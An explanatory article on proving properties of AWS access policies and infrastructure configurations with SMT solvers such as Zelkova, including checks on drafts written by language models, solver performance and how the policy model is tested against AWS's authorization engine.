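# Solver-based checking of AI-generated cloud configurations and access policies

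## What are cloud access policies and infrastructure code, and what can a solver prove about them?

Solver-based checking of cloud configurations uses automated logic tools to prove facts about the files that set up a cloud system, for instance that no stranger can read a company's stored documents. Cloud computing means renting storage, computers and networks over the internet instead of owning them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has millions of customers, and each decides who may read its files and which of its machines the internet can reach. Customers write these decisions in text files called configurations, where one wrong word can make a private archive public. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now draft configurations too. AWS was already running logic solvers on its customers' configurations in 2018, and the same solvers work on a model's draft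 without change.

### Infrastructure code

Infrastructure code is text that a program uses to build a cloud system. Terraform is a widely used program of this kind. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* describes its language as declarative, meaning the user writes down the desired end state and Terraform works out which resources to create or destroy, and in what order. Terraform shows a plan of the changes before applying them. CloudFormation, AWS's own tool, works from similar files. The CloudFormation example below sets up a storage bucket, a policy for the bucket and a firewall rule.

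```yaml
Resources:
  ReportsBucket:
    Type: AWS::S3::Bucket
    Properties:
      BucketName: example-reports

  ReportsBucketPolicy:
    Type: AWS::S3::BucketPolicy
    Properties:
      Bucket: !Ref ReportsBucket
      PolicyDocument:
        Version: "2012-10-17"
        Statement:
          - Effect: Allow
            Principal:
              AWS: arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/report-builder
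            Action: s3:GetObject
            Resource: arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*

  OfficeLogin:
    Type: AWS::EC2::SecurityGroup
    Properties:
      GroupDescription: SSH from the office network only
      SecurityGroupIngress:
        - IpProtocol: tcp
          FromPort: 22
          ToPort: 22
          CidrIp: 203.0.113.0/24
```

A bucket is a container for files in Amazon S3, the AWS storage service. The policy lets one role, `report-builder`, read any file in the bucket (`GetObject` is the read operation). A role is an identity that a person or program can take on for a time. The strings that begin with `arn:` are the unique names AWS gives to everything it hosts. The last block is a security group, which AWS describes as a virtual firewall. Each inbound rule has a protocol, a range of ports and a source. Port 22 is for SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote machine, and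 the source here is a block of 256 office addresses. If the source were `0.0.0.0/0`, the rule would admit every address on the internet, and anyone could try to log in.

None of these resources exists until someone deploys the file, so a check can run before any data is at risk. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, ranks this advantage among the most important.

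### How a policy grants or denies access

An access policy is a machine-readable list of statements that set out who may do what to which cloud resource, and under what conditions. AWS policies use the language of Identity and Access Management (IAM), the service that controls access to AWS resources. Each statement has an *effect*, which is either Allow or Deny. Its *principal* is the user, role, account or service that makes the request. A policy attached to a user or role omits the principal, because that user or role is the principal. The *action* is the operation, such as reading a file, and the *resource* is what it acts on. An optional *condition* limits the statement to certain requests, such as those from a given network address. In actions and resources, `*` matches any number of characters and `?` matches exactly one. For example, `example-reports/*` covers every file in the `example-reports`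 bucket, including files uploaded later.

AWS (2025) explains how the statements combine. AWS denies every request by default, except those from the account's root user, who starts with full access. A matching Allow statement grants the request unless a Deny statement also matches. The order of the statements doesn't matter.

Implicit and explicit denials look the same to the person locked out, but they need different fixes. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* calls a denial implicit when no statement matches the request, which can be fixed by adding a matching Allow statement. If a Deny statement matches, the denial is explicit, and adding an Allow won't help until someone removes or narrows the Deny.

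Several policies usually apply to one request. The user and the bucket may each have one, and the company may set limits for its whole organisation. The enforcement code checks all of them for a matching Deny before it considers any Allow. If there is none, an Allow in either the user's or the resource's policy is enough for most resources within a single account, as long as the organisation's limits also permit the action. Policies are hard to review by eye because what an Allow grants depends on every Deny that overlaps it, possibly in another file.

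### Two ways for a draft to be wrong

Call the language model that writes a policy or infrastructure code the drafting model, and its text the draft until someone accepts or deploys it. Suppose an administrator asks a drafting model for a bucket policy with three rules. The `report-builder` role can read every file; the `intern` role can read everything outside the `payroll` folder; nobody else can read anything. The model might return this:

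```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/payroll/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The draft has two access errors, even though its syntax is valid and its layout looks sensible (it opens the bucket, then closes the sensitive folder). The `*` in the principal of the Allow statement stands for everybody, so the draft wrongly lets a stranger without an AWS account read `q3.pdf`. The Deny statement also covers everybody, including `report-builder`, so that role cannot read `payroll/march.csv`. The role's access to that file is *required access*, meaning access that a policy must grant for the system to work.

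The obvious repair is to narrow the Deny statement to the `intern` role. `report-builder` then gets its payroll files, and so does the entire internet. Even the intern can have them, by sending the request without logging in. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, work through the same trap with a university course folder. Their policy lets everybody read the folder and denies the exam answers to students, which leaves the answers open to anyone who is not a student. (AWS offers a setting, S3 Block Public Access, that rejects such policies where it is switched on. It relies on the kind of proof described below.)

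A full check of a policy must look for both excess access and missing access. Excess access can go unnoticed for years, while missing access tends to get noticed quickly because a program stops working and someone complains. But checking only for excess isn't enough, because a useless policy with no statements at all would pass. Backes and colleagues let the administrator write an upper or lower limit in the IAM language itself, as a *reference policy* that states the most, or the least, access another policy should grant. AWS has used the lower limit in practice. When a customer signs up for GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, a solver confirms that the customer's policy grants the permissions GuardDuty needs.

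If the administrator already has a correct policy, a solver can check whether the draft allows any requests that policy refuses, and whether it refuses any that policy allows. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, use this comparison to classify drafts as equivalent to the intended policy, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable. An incomparable draft has both errors, as the payroll draft does. Most drafts that GPT-4, a model now long out of date, wrote from loosely worded descriptions were incomparable, so the two errors can easily occur together.

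### What an SMT solver does

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver is a program that takes a logical formula over strings, numbers and bits and decides whether any values can make it true. If some can, it gives an example. To prove that a statement holds for all values, a user gives the solver the statement's negation. Any values that make the negation true are a counterexample to the statement. If there are none, the statement is proved.

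AWS illustrates this with school algebra in a post on its security blog. Asked to prove that *x* + *y* is always greater than *x* − *y*, a solver finds a case where it fails, such as *x* = 5 and *y* = −1. If *y* is assumed to be positive, the solver can prove the statement for all values. Solvers can also prove statements about text. For example, joining a string *b* to a string *a* always gives a result at least as long as *a*, but not always a longer one, because *b* may be empty. Errors in policies are often edge cases like these that the writer did not consider.

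The solver works on a formula that describes all the values, because trying them one by one would never end. Byron Cook, who founded the automated reasoning group at AWS, explained the principle to Software Engineering Daily (2026) with the formula "x is less than y", which stands for an infinite set of pairs of numbers.

For an access policy, the variables are the parts of a request: who is asking, for which action, on which resource, and from where. Zelkova, an AWS tool, translates IAM policies into formulas over these variables and uses SMT solvers to answer questions about them. For example, a solver can compare the payroll draft with a reference policy that contains exactly the access the administrator asked for. It can find a request that the draft allows but the reference policy does not, such as an anonymous caller reading `q3.pdf`, and a request that the reference policy allows but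 the draft does not, such as `report-builder` reading `payroll/march.csv`. Each of these is a *counterexample*, a concrete request that breaks the property being checked. For a network, the counterexample is a path along which traffic can travel. An administrator who knows no logic can still read a counterexample and see what is wrong.

### Testing, scanning and proving

The most familiar way to check a policy is to try some requests. AWS's IAM Policy Simulator does this, evaluating requests one at a time. For the payroll draft, an administrator might test that `report-builder` can read `q3.pdf`, that the intern can read it too, and that the intern cannot read `payroll/march.csv`. The draft passes all three tests. It would fail a fourth, that `report-builder` can read the payroll file, because it withholds that access. After the bad repair, all four tests pass even though the payroll is open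 to the world, because none of them tries a request from a stranger. Backes and colleagues report that people who tried to list all possible requests quickly found it intractable.

A pattern scanner looks for known bad patterns in the text of a configuration without working out its full meaning. A scanner that flags every Allow statement with `*` as its principal would catch the payroll draft, at almost no cost. It would also flag a harmless policy that has the same `*` but a condition limiting access to the company's own network. And it would miss a policy in AWS's blog post, whose author wanted to keep one account out of a bucket and wrote a statement that *allows* every principal except that account. No `*` stands in for the principal there, yet almost everybody in the world has access. (The remedy was an explicit Deny.)

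One can add rules for each of these cases, but a list of patterns is unlikely to cover every trap in the language. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that differ only in a prefix, `ForAllValues`, on the condition. Both seem to accept messages only from a single named source. With the prefix, however, the condition is also met when a request carries no source at all, so anyone can write to the queue. Other conditions are weak for reasons outside the policy language. AWS's reference page for bucket policies shows one that allows reading only when the request appears to come from a link on a given website, and warns that anyone can forge that detail. A scanner that treats any condition as a restriction would accept this policy. A solver treats the detail as a variable that can take any value, so a stranger who supplies the right one is a counterexample to "only our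 staff can read this".

A clean result from a proof covers every request of the kind being checked, whereas a passed test covers one request and a clean scan only means that the text contains none of the listed patterns. For example, if IAM Access Analyzer, the AWS service through which customers use Zelkova-based checks, does not flag a bucket as public, every request from the public would fail, including those nobody has thought of. If it does flag the bucket, at least one such request would succeed.

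This quality is called *soundness*. A check is sound if it never reports that a property holds when, in its model, the property fails. A sound check can leave a question unanswered, so Zelkova can return "unknown" when a policy contains something it cannot handle or the solvers run out of time. Guessing "safe" in those cases would be unsound. The proof covers only a mathematical description of the policy language, so it would not reveal a difference between that description and how AWS's servers behave. Every formal proof about a computer system has such a limit, and Cook mentions compilers and microprocessors as things usually taken for granted in a proof.

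### The claim under test

Many people hope to apply mathematical proof to what AI systems produce. Two arguments support the claim that cloud configurations are the clearest case where this already happens.

The checker analyzes the finished file, so the same text gets the same result whether a person or a machine wrote it. It needs no access to the drafting model and no theory of how the model works. Cook made this point about AWS's own systems in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning* (2026), saying that the company can use the proof tools it had already deployed to check the changes that AI agents make.

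The other reason given is that the property to be proved is simple and agreed. "No stranger can read this bucket" fits in a sentence, and few owners of private files would dispute it. It also concerns only one request at a time. Cook's examples for AI agents are harder to write down because they describe behaviour over time, such as two operations that must strictly alternate. In the same conversation, he lists getting people to agree on rules, and on what the rules mean, among the biggest challenges in his field. One of his examples is Amazon's effort to settle the details of what AWS policies mean.

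## How does Zelkova prove a property of an access policy?

Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula that is true for requests the policy allows and false for all others. An SMT solver can then answer questions about the policy by checking the formula. Backes and colleagues published the translation in 2018, and AWS still uses it for single policies. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) builds on it and adds a layer for requests that several policies govern together. Work outside AWS, such as *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), uses a formula of the same form.

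### From statements to a formula

The formula has a variable for each part of a request: *p* for the principal, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource. It also has variables for what AWS calls condition keys, the details that conditions can test, such as `aws:SourceIp`, the network address the request comes from.

A statement matches a request only if all its parts match. Within a part, the listed values are alternatives, so a statement that names two actions matches a request for either one. In the notation below, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

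```
statement =   (p is one of the listed principals)
            ∧ (a is one of the listed actions)
            ∧ (r is one of the listed resources)
            ∧ (every condition holds)

policy    =   (allow 1 ∨ allow 2 ∨ ...) ∧ ¬(deny 1 ∨ deny 2 ∨ ...)
```

The last line contains all the rules for combining statements. If no Allow statement matches, the first bracket is false and the policy denies the request by default. If any Deny statement matches, the second bracket is true, and the ¬ in front of it makes the whole formula false. The order of the statements doesn't matter, because "A or B" means the same as "B or A".

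### The university example

Backes and colleagues work through two policies for a course folder called `cs240`. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants (`tas`) read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y is the faulty one, which lets everybody read the whole folder and then denies the answers to students. The formulas are:

```
X0 = (p = students) ∧ (a = getObject) ∧ (r = cs240/Exam.pdf)
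X1 = (p = tas) ∧ (a = getObject)
     ∧ (r = cs240/Answer.pdf ∨ r = cs240/Exam.pdf)
X  = X0 ∨ X1

Y0 = (a = getObject) ∧ (r matches cs240/*)
Y1 = (p = students) ∧ (a = getObject) ∧ (r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
Y  = Y0 ∧ ¬Y1
```

*Y0* doesn't mention *p*, because its principal is `*` and every principal matches that.

Y allows everything that X allows if the implication X ⇒ Y holds. To check this, Zelkova gives the solver the negation, X ∧ ¬Y, which describes a request that X allows and Y refuses. Y refuses a request only if *Y0* is false or *Y1* is true. *Y0* cannot be false here, since every file that X mentions is in the `cs240` folder. *Y1* is true only when a student asks for the answers, and X never allows that. No request satisfies X ∧ ¬Y, so the implication holds.

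The table shows why the reverse implication, Y ⇒ X, fails. All its requests are for `getObject`, and "visitor" means anyone who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant.

| Request | X | Y0 | Y1 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| students, `Exam.pdf` | true | true | false | true |
| tas, `Exam.pdf` | true | true | false | true |
| tas, `Answer.pdf` | true | true | false | true |
| students, `Answer.pdf` | false | true | true | false |
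| students, `ClassRoster.pdf` | false | true | false | true |
| visitor, `Answer.pdf` | false | true | false | true |

The first three rows list the only requests that X allows, and Y allows them too. Either of the last two rows refutes Y ⇒ X, because Y allows a visitor to read the exam answers and a student to read the class roster, and X allows neither.

Zelkova checks the implication in both directions and reports one of four results. If both implications hold, the policies are equivalent. If only X ⇒ Y holds, as here, X is less permissive than Y. If only Y ⇒ X holds, X is more permissive. If neither holds, the policies are incomparable.

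In 2018 the user saw only this verdict. Whenever an implication failed, the solver had found a concrete request as a counterexample, but Zelkova did not yet show it to the user. Backes and colleagues listed doing so as future work.

### Wildcards, letter case, addresses and missing keys

Much of the effort in the translation goes into the details of the policy language. A mistake there could make the solver prove something false about the real policy.

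Wildcards are the most common difficulty. For a pattern with one or two `*` wildcards, Zelkova uses simple tests on the start, middle and end of the string. For example, `cs2*/*Exam` becomes "starts with `cs2`, contains `/` and ends with `Exam`". These tests can accept a string that the pattern doesn't match, because the parts they check can overlap. The string `abc` starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`, but it doesn't match `ab*bc`, which only matches strings of at least four characters. Zelkova therefore adds a clause that rules out `abc`.

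The simple tests don't work for patterns with three or more `*` wildcards. Testing `a*b*c*d` by checking that the string contains a `b` and a `c` would wrongly accept `acbd`, where the two letters are in the wrong order. Zelkova translates such patterns, and any pattern with a `?`, into regular expressions, a standard notation for string patterns that can specify order. Regular expressions are harder for solvers to handle than the simple tests.

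Some IAM operators compare text exactly and others ignore case. If every comparison on a key ignores case, Zelkova can convert the values to lower case, but this can give wrong results when a policy mixes the two kinds. Suppose one condition requires a folder prefix to be exactly `UpLoads`, and another requires it to be `Uploads` in any mixture of cases. A request with the prefix `UpLoads` meets both. Converting the second value to lower case would require the same string to equal both `UpLoads` and `uploads`, so the solver would wrongly find that the policy allows nothing. Zelkova instead leaves the exact comparison alone and turns the other into a regular expression that accepts either case for each letter, beginning `[uU][pP][lL]`.

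For network addresses, Zelkova works with bits. An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, and `11.22.33.0/24` means all addresses that share the first 24 bits of `11.22.33.0`. Zelkova sets the other eight bits to zero with a mask and compares what is left:

```
11.22.33.0/24:   (ip & 0xFFFFFF00) = 0x0B162100
11.22.0.0/16:    (ip & 0xFFFF0000) = 0x0B160000
```

A solver can prove that the first line implies the second. If someone replaces the `/24` block in a policy with the `/16` block, the range grows from 256 addresses to 65,536, and the comparison shows that the new policy is more permissive.

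Finally, a request may lack a key. For example, only some requests include the identifier of the private network they came from. Zelkova gives each key a second variable, which is true if the key is present. An ordinary condition such as `StringEquals` requires the key to be present and to have the right value. With the suffix `IfExists`, the condition requires the right value only when the key is present, so a request without the key satisfies it.

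### A condition that restricts nothing

The treatment of missing keys explains the message-queue policy from Backes and colleagues, which looks restricted but lets anyone write to the queue. In full IAM syntax the statement looks like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "sqs:SendMessage",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ForAllValues:ArnEquals": {
      "aws:SourceArn": "arn:aws:sns:us-east-1:111122223333:mytopic"
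    }
  }
}
```

The writer wants the queue to accept messages only from the source called `mytopic`. Without the `ForAllValues` prefix, the statement does that. The two versions of the condition have these formulas, where *exists* is true if the request names a source:

```
ArnEquals:               exists ∧ (source = mytopic)
ForAllValues:ArnEquals:  exists ⇒ (source = mytopic)
```

When a request has no source, *exists* is false. The first formula is then false, so the statement doesn't apply. The second is true, because an implication is true whenever its left side is false, just as "all the values equal `mytopic`" is true of an empty list. With the second version, anyone can therefore send a message by leaving out the source. Zelkova's built-in check for public queues marks the first version as safe and the second as open to anyone.

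Zelkova needs no separate rules for `ForAllValues`, `IfExists` and Deny statements, because their effects all follow from the one formula for the policy. A pattern scanner would need one rule for `ForAllValues` and another for `IfExists`, even though both produce the same formula. It would also need to treat Deny statements differently, because in a Deny statement a condition that holds when the key is missing blocks more requests and usually makes the policy safer.

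### Stating a rule as a reference policy

Zelkova's comparison of two policies can also check a security rule if the administrator writes the rule as a reference policy. A policy P satisfies an upper limit U if P ⇒ U, which means P allows nothing outside U. It satisfies a lower limit L if L ⇒ P, which means P allows at least everything L allows.

In the university example, the administrator decides that people may read the department's files only from the university's private network, `vpc-111bbb222`. The reference policy needs two Allow statements. The first allows `getObject` for requests from that network, and the second allows every other action from anywhere.

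The second statement would be reckless in a real policy, but the upper limit needs it because the rule is only about reading. Without it, any policy that let staff upload a file would exceed the limit, although the rule doesn't mention uploads. Adding it means that U refuses only attempts to read files from outside the network, so if the solver finds a request that P allows and U refuses, the request must be one of those attempts.

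Policy Y fails this check, and so does the careful policy X. X names the right people and files but doesn't restrict the network, so a student could read the exam from home. The solver can show that X conflicts with the rule, but it can't determine whether the university wants to allow access from home.

To check a lower limit L, the solver instead looks for a request that L allows and P refuses, such as `report-builder`'s request for `payroll/march.csv` under the earlier payroll draft.

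AWS uses the same method in its own check for public buckets. Zelkova compares the customer's policy with a built-in policy that gives anonymous users access. The customer doesn't have to write anything for this check, although AWS had to decide what "public" should mean.

### Hard in theory, fast in practice

Backes and colleagues note that wildcards make the comparison problem PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (polynomial in the size of the input) and no limit on time. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly on every input.

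The difficulty comes from strings that must match some patterns and avoid others. A solver has to track how far the string has got in each pattern, and ten patterns with ten positions each give ten billion combinations.

Real policies rarely come near this. In a random sample of one million questions that customers and AWS services had put to Zelkova, 99% took less than 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy and build the formula. The policy language has no loops, and it can compare numbers but not add them. Lotz, Goel and colleagues point out in *Solving String Constraints Using SAT* that Zelkova's formulas never join two unknown strings together, which is one of the hardest things to reason about. Backes and colleagues found that when no request satisfied a formula, the contradiction always lay in the simple tests, such as two different required prefixes, and the solver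 could ignore the complicated patterns.

Some questions are still hard for the solvers, and it isn't always obvious which. In 2018, neither of Zelkova's two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could decide whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, because the first `*` in the second pattern can absorb the extra `b`. A small change in how a formula was written could also turn a question that a solver answered quickly into one it never finished.

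For this reason Zelkova gives each question to several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. Alongside Z3 and CVC4, it runs AWS's own solver, Z3Automata, which converts regular expressions into state machines. In a sample of two million checks, Z3 was fastest in about 96% and CVC4 in nearly all the rest. Z3Automata was fastest only 525 times, but often on questions that the other two would never have finished. Such questions are rare, but they come up regularly when a service receives millions of questions a day.

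When no solver finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown", and the calling service must choose how to handle that result. A service that blocks public buckets must treat "unknown" as "public" to keep its guarantee, so the owner of a private bucket can lose access because the solvers were too slow.

### Current solvers and scale

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues listed four solvers: Z3, CVC4, its successor cvc5, and NFA2SAT, which Lotz and colleagues describe. NFA2SAT reduces a question about strings to one about true-or-false variables. It first shrinks the alphabet. The standard for SMT solvers allows 196,608 characters, but a formula usually contains fewer than a hundred, and the rest are interchangeable in its patterns. NFA2SAT can therefore keep only the characters in the formula, plus one spare for each string variable. It then searches for short strings that satisfy the formula, raising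 the length limit step by step. If it reaches a length beyond which no new solution is possible and has still found none, it has proved that none exists. An earlier tool for a different policy language stopped at a fixed limit, which Backes and colleagues criticise as unsound.

Lotz and colleagues found that NFA2SAT does best when a solution exists, while conventional solvers do better when there is none, so the two work well together. Keeping CVC4 alongside cvc5 makes sense for a similar reason, because a new version of a solver is not faster on every question. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* includes a rule of thumb from cvc5's developers that a change to the code improves results about 80% of the time and worsens them the other 20%.

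*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) gives more recent timings. The researchers checked whether each of 700,000 policies that mention network addresses was public, with a limit of three seconds. They tried two ways of writing the formula. Both took 8 milliseconds on average, but the first ran out of time on 13 policies and the second on 7. With the second, which all four solvers can handle, NFA2SAT was the fastest on 15% of the policies and cvc5 on 13%. Z3, which was usually the fastest in 2018, came first on only 241 policies. (Most of the remaining 72% are labelled "trivial", which seems to mean that no solver was needed.) The policies and hardware differ from those of 2018, so the speeds are not directly comparable. But the change in which solver was fastest suggests that AWS was right not to depend on just one.

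Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day in 2018. More recent figures are around a billion, but they count different things:

- Whalen, in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, puts AWS's total at more than one billion solver calls a day, for policies, networks, program code and hardware together.
- Amazon Science gives about one billion a day for cvc5 alone, across IAM Access Analyzer and two of Amazon's AI products.
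- SAtRes' *Visiting Armin Biere and Robert Jones* (2026), a research group's report of a talk by an AWS scientist, gives one billion a day for access to S3 buckets.

None of these figures is a count of policies checked. Zelkova sends each question to several solvers, so there are more solver calls than questions.

### Is a proof necessary?

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary" for access policies. Kaushik had helped build a simplified version of Zelkova from the 2018 paper, for customers who couldn't use the original. Kaushik also argued that comparing policies is an awkward way to state broad rules, but still encouraged the audience to adopt tools like Zelkova, as long as they were careful about how much value to expect.

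Some of the evidence favours Kaushik. If about 72% of the policies in the 2024 sample were trivial, a much simpler program could probably have judged many of them correctly. The contradictions that solvers find also tend to be simple. An organisation with a few short policies, all written in the same style, might do well with a scanner and a careful reviewer.

However, a scanner can still misjudge a policy that is easy for a solver. The formula for the `ForAllValues` queue has one implication, which any solver would handle at once, but the policy's text is misleading about what the policy does. The share of trivial policies is therefore weak evidence of how many mistakes a scanner would miss. The best evidence would be a count of real misconfigurations that a solver catches and a well-maintained scanner does not, and none of the figures above is such a count.

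Zelkova takes milliseconds to prove a property and needs no expert once someone has written the translation, whereas in many areas of software a proof takes experts months. Effort is therefore a weak argument against proof here. Kaushik also asked whether some policies take Zelkova too long to analyse. Some do, but in the 2024 sample they were at most 13 in 700,000.

Another easy alternative is to ask a language model what a policy allows. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* shows the weakness of this through the example of a user who has edited a policy and wants to know which requests it now permits. The model's description is imprecise, so the user can't tell whether the edit had the intended effect.

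The criticism about broad rules is harder to answer because, as Kaushik put it, a verification is only as strong as its specification. The limit on reading files needed a second statement to allow everything the rule didn't cover, and an administrator could easily leave that out. Some rules don't fit the method. A reference policy describes a set of requests, so it can express the rule that nobody outside the network may read a file, but not the rule that no single person may both submit and approve a payment, because either request is acceptable on its own.

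### A customer who wanted the proof

Some customers want a guarantee because they have made a promise to someone else. Stedi, a company that stores and processes other businesses' data on AWS, wanted to show that its own staff could never access that data, which no number of passed tests could establish. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe the checker they built with Z3, using the encoding from the 2018 paper.

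Given a set of permissions S, such as reading and writing any stored file, the checker first tests whether each role R can do everything in S, which is the implication S ⇒ R. If not, the role might still be able to do part of S, so the checker then tests whether any request satisfies both S and R. If none does, this proves that the role can do nothing in S. (The second test is the same as comparing R with an upper limit that contains everything except S.) If the role can do some of S but not all, the checker labels it "inconclusive".

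The "inconclusive" results were the most useful. In a test for roles outside the customer's control that could read and write files, the engineers expected to find three roles with full access and none with partial access. The checker found those three and a fourth that could read any file but not write. Jeon and colleagues describe this as insufficient evidence for a decision. But the solver had established that the role could read and that it could not write, and the answer looked uncertain only because the engineers had combined reading and writing in one question. The fourth role is an important find for a company that wants to keep its staff away from customer data.

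The checker is more limited than Zelkova. It ignores conditions, so it could not have distinguished the two message-queue policies. Ignoring a condition on an Allow statement is safe for Stedi's purpose, because it only overstates what a role can do. But ignoring one on a Deny statement is unsafe, because the checker then treats the statement as blocking requests that it doesn't block. The checker also leaves out policies attached to resources, such as bucket policies, which can share data with people outside the account.

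It is also slower. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, half the checks took less than 58 milliseconds and 90% took less than 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took over 12 seconds, and the engineers saw other cases that took a minute or more. Wildcards were the main cause. Stedi had only one solver and encoded every wildcard as a regular expression, whereas Zelkova uses the simpler tests when it can.

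## Does the solver's model match what AWS enforces?

A Zelkova proof is reliable only to the extent that its formula matches the behavior of the AWS authorization engine. This Java program allows or denies each access request and handles about a billion requests per second.

We have good reason to trust the formula for a single policy, because AWS has run Zelkova in production for over seven years and tested it heavily. But when several policies apply to one request, they interact in ways that a formula for one policy cannot express.

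### Three requests across two accounts

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the problem with a role called Ace in account 111, which requests access to read a file in a bucket called Photo in account 222. The result depends on the policy attached to Ace (in AWS's terms, an identity-based policy) and the one attached to the bucket (a resource-based policy). An Allow in either would usually be enough within a single account, but across accounts both policies must allow the request.

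| Case | Bucket's policy | Ace's policy | Engine's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lets account 111 read | none | deny |
| B | none | lets Ace read Photo | deny |
| C | lets account 111 read | lets Ace read Photo | allow |

In case A, nobody in account 111 has passed the access on to Ace. In case B, account 222 never gave any access. In case C, account 222 trusts account 111 as a whole, and the administrator of account 111 passes the access on to Ace, which is called *delegation*. Delegation lets a company share a bucket with a partner without knowing the names of the partner's roles, and the partner can pass on only the access it has.

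Suppose a checker asks Zelkova whether each policy, on its own, lets Ace read the file. For Ace's policy, the answers in the three cases are no, yes and yes. For the bucket's policy, the answer is always no, because the policy names `111` or nobody, and the request comes from `111/Ace`, which is a different string.

No rule can combine the two answers correctly in every case, because cases B and C produce the same pair of answers, but the engine denies the request in B and allows it in C. For example, allowing the request only if both answers are yes gives the right result in cases A and B but the wrong one in case C, where the checker would report that Ace cannot read the photos when it can. This error is dangerous, and it means the checker would not be sound.

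Checking policies separately can also make a request look allowed when AWS would deny it. For example, a bucket's policy may allow a role in the same account to perform an action that the role's own policy explicitly denies. Someone who checks only the bucket's policy would miss the denial.

### One policy, two principals

AWS's solution is a tool called IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer. It uses Zelkova for the meaning of each policy and adds a small language that describes how the engine combines them. The main operation in this language evaluates one policy for a chosen principal. To handle delegation, the tool evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111:

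```
allowed =   (Ace's policy allows 111/Ace)
          ∧ (   (bucket's policy allows 111/Ace)
              ∨ (bucket's policy allows 111) )
```

The engine also refuses the request if a Deny statement matches in any of these three evaluations, but case C has no Deny statements. With the contents of the two policies filled in, the three parts are:

```
Ace's policy, for 111/Ace:     a = s3:GetObject ∧ r matches Photo/* ∧ "111/Ace" = "111/Ace"
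bucket's policy, for 111/Ace:  a = s3:GetObject ∧ "111/Ace" = "111"
bucket's policy, for 111:      a = s3:GetObject ∧ "111" = "111"
```

The second line is false, because `111/Ace` and `111` are different strings. The third is true for any read, so the formula reduces to "the action is `GetObject` and the file is in Photo", and the request succeeds. In case A the first line would be false, and in case B the second and third would both be false, so the same structure gives the engine's decision in all three cases.

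The string comparisons are useful when the principal is a variable, because the solver can then search for any role that could read the photos. They look pointless here because the example has a fixed requester. The full model also has clauses for other kinds of principal, such as a temporary session under a role, where access may pass through several steps of delegation.

Because the model is written in the small language, an engineer can match each line of it to a line of the engine. Barnett and colleagues also considered two simpler ways to build the model. Translating the engine's Java code directly would have produced formulas that are hard for people and solvers to analyse, since much of the code is there for speed. The other option was to work from the public documentation, which is too general to compare with the code.

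### Testing the model

To check the match, the researchers ran the same cases through the model, the production engine, and a program they wrote by hand from AWS's public documentation.

Choosing the cases was difficult because randomly generated policies and requests mostly made no sense together, and the policy files were too complex for tools that explore a program's paths automatically. The researchers therefore varied only what should affect how the engine combines policies: the types of policy present, and whether each policy allowed a given principal, explicitly denied it or had no matching statement. This gave about 1,500 cases.

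The model and the engine agreed on all of them. The program written from the documentation missed two edge cases, and AWS corrected the documentation. One involved `NotPrincipal`, which makes a statement apply to everyone except the principals it names. The documentation had not fully explained how this element works with a permissions boundary, which is a cap on what a user or role may do. AWS now warns customers not to use `NotPrincipal` in a Deny statement for users or roles that have a boundary. A person or language model that relied on the old text could have predicted the engine's decision incorrectly.

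This is strong evidence for the part of the model that combines policies. If the engine's decision depends only on the types of policy and the result of each, the number of combinations is limited, and the test was designed to include them all.

This is still a test rather than a proof, for two reasons. That assumption rests on the researchers' study of the engine, not on a proof about its code, and each test case stands for countless policies that reach the same verdict in different ways. The researchers treated Zelkova's interpretation of single policies as already tested, so this test could miss a mistake in how Zelkova handles an unusual condition. It could also miss a fault that appears only when a particular condition occurs with a particular combination of policies. A proof would have to cover the Java program for every policy and request, and AWS would have to repeat it whenever the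 program changed.

The evidence that the model is accurate therefore comes from testing, which solvers are supposed to improve on. But AWS can test the model once, with experts who know the engine, and then use it for millions of proofs.

Some further evidence comes from an Amazon security tool that had combined policies using its own custom calls to Zelkova. On 3,819 of the tool's requests, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer gave the same results and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. Both methods depend on Zelkova, however, so they could share its mistakes. The tool's owners switched to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, partly because of the 1,500 cases, and could then include more types of policy.

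Ordinary testing tools also rely on a model that can differ from the engine. Akaike (2026), in *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*, describes two such differences in the IAM Policy Simulator. Until an update in July 2026, the simulator did not correctly evaluate service control policies (SCPs), the limits a company sets for its accounts, if they contained conditions. The web version has no field for the account that owns a resource, so it treats a bucket in another account as if it were in the same one and can predict success for a request that the engine would refuse.

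### Speed and use inside Amazon

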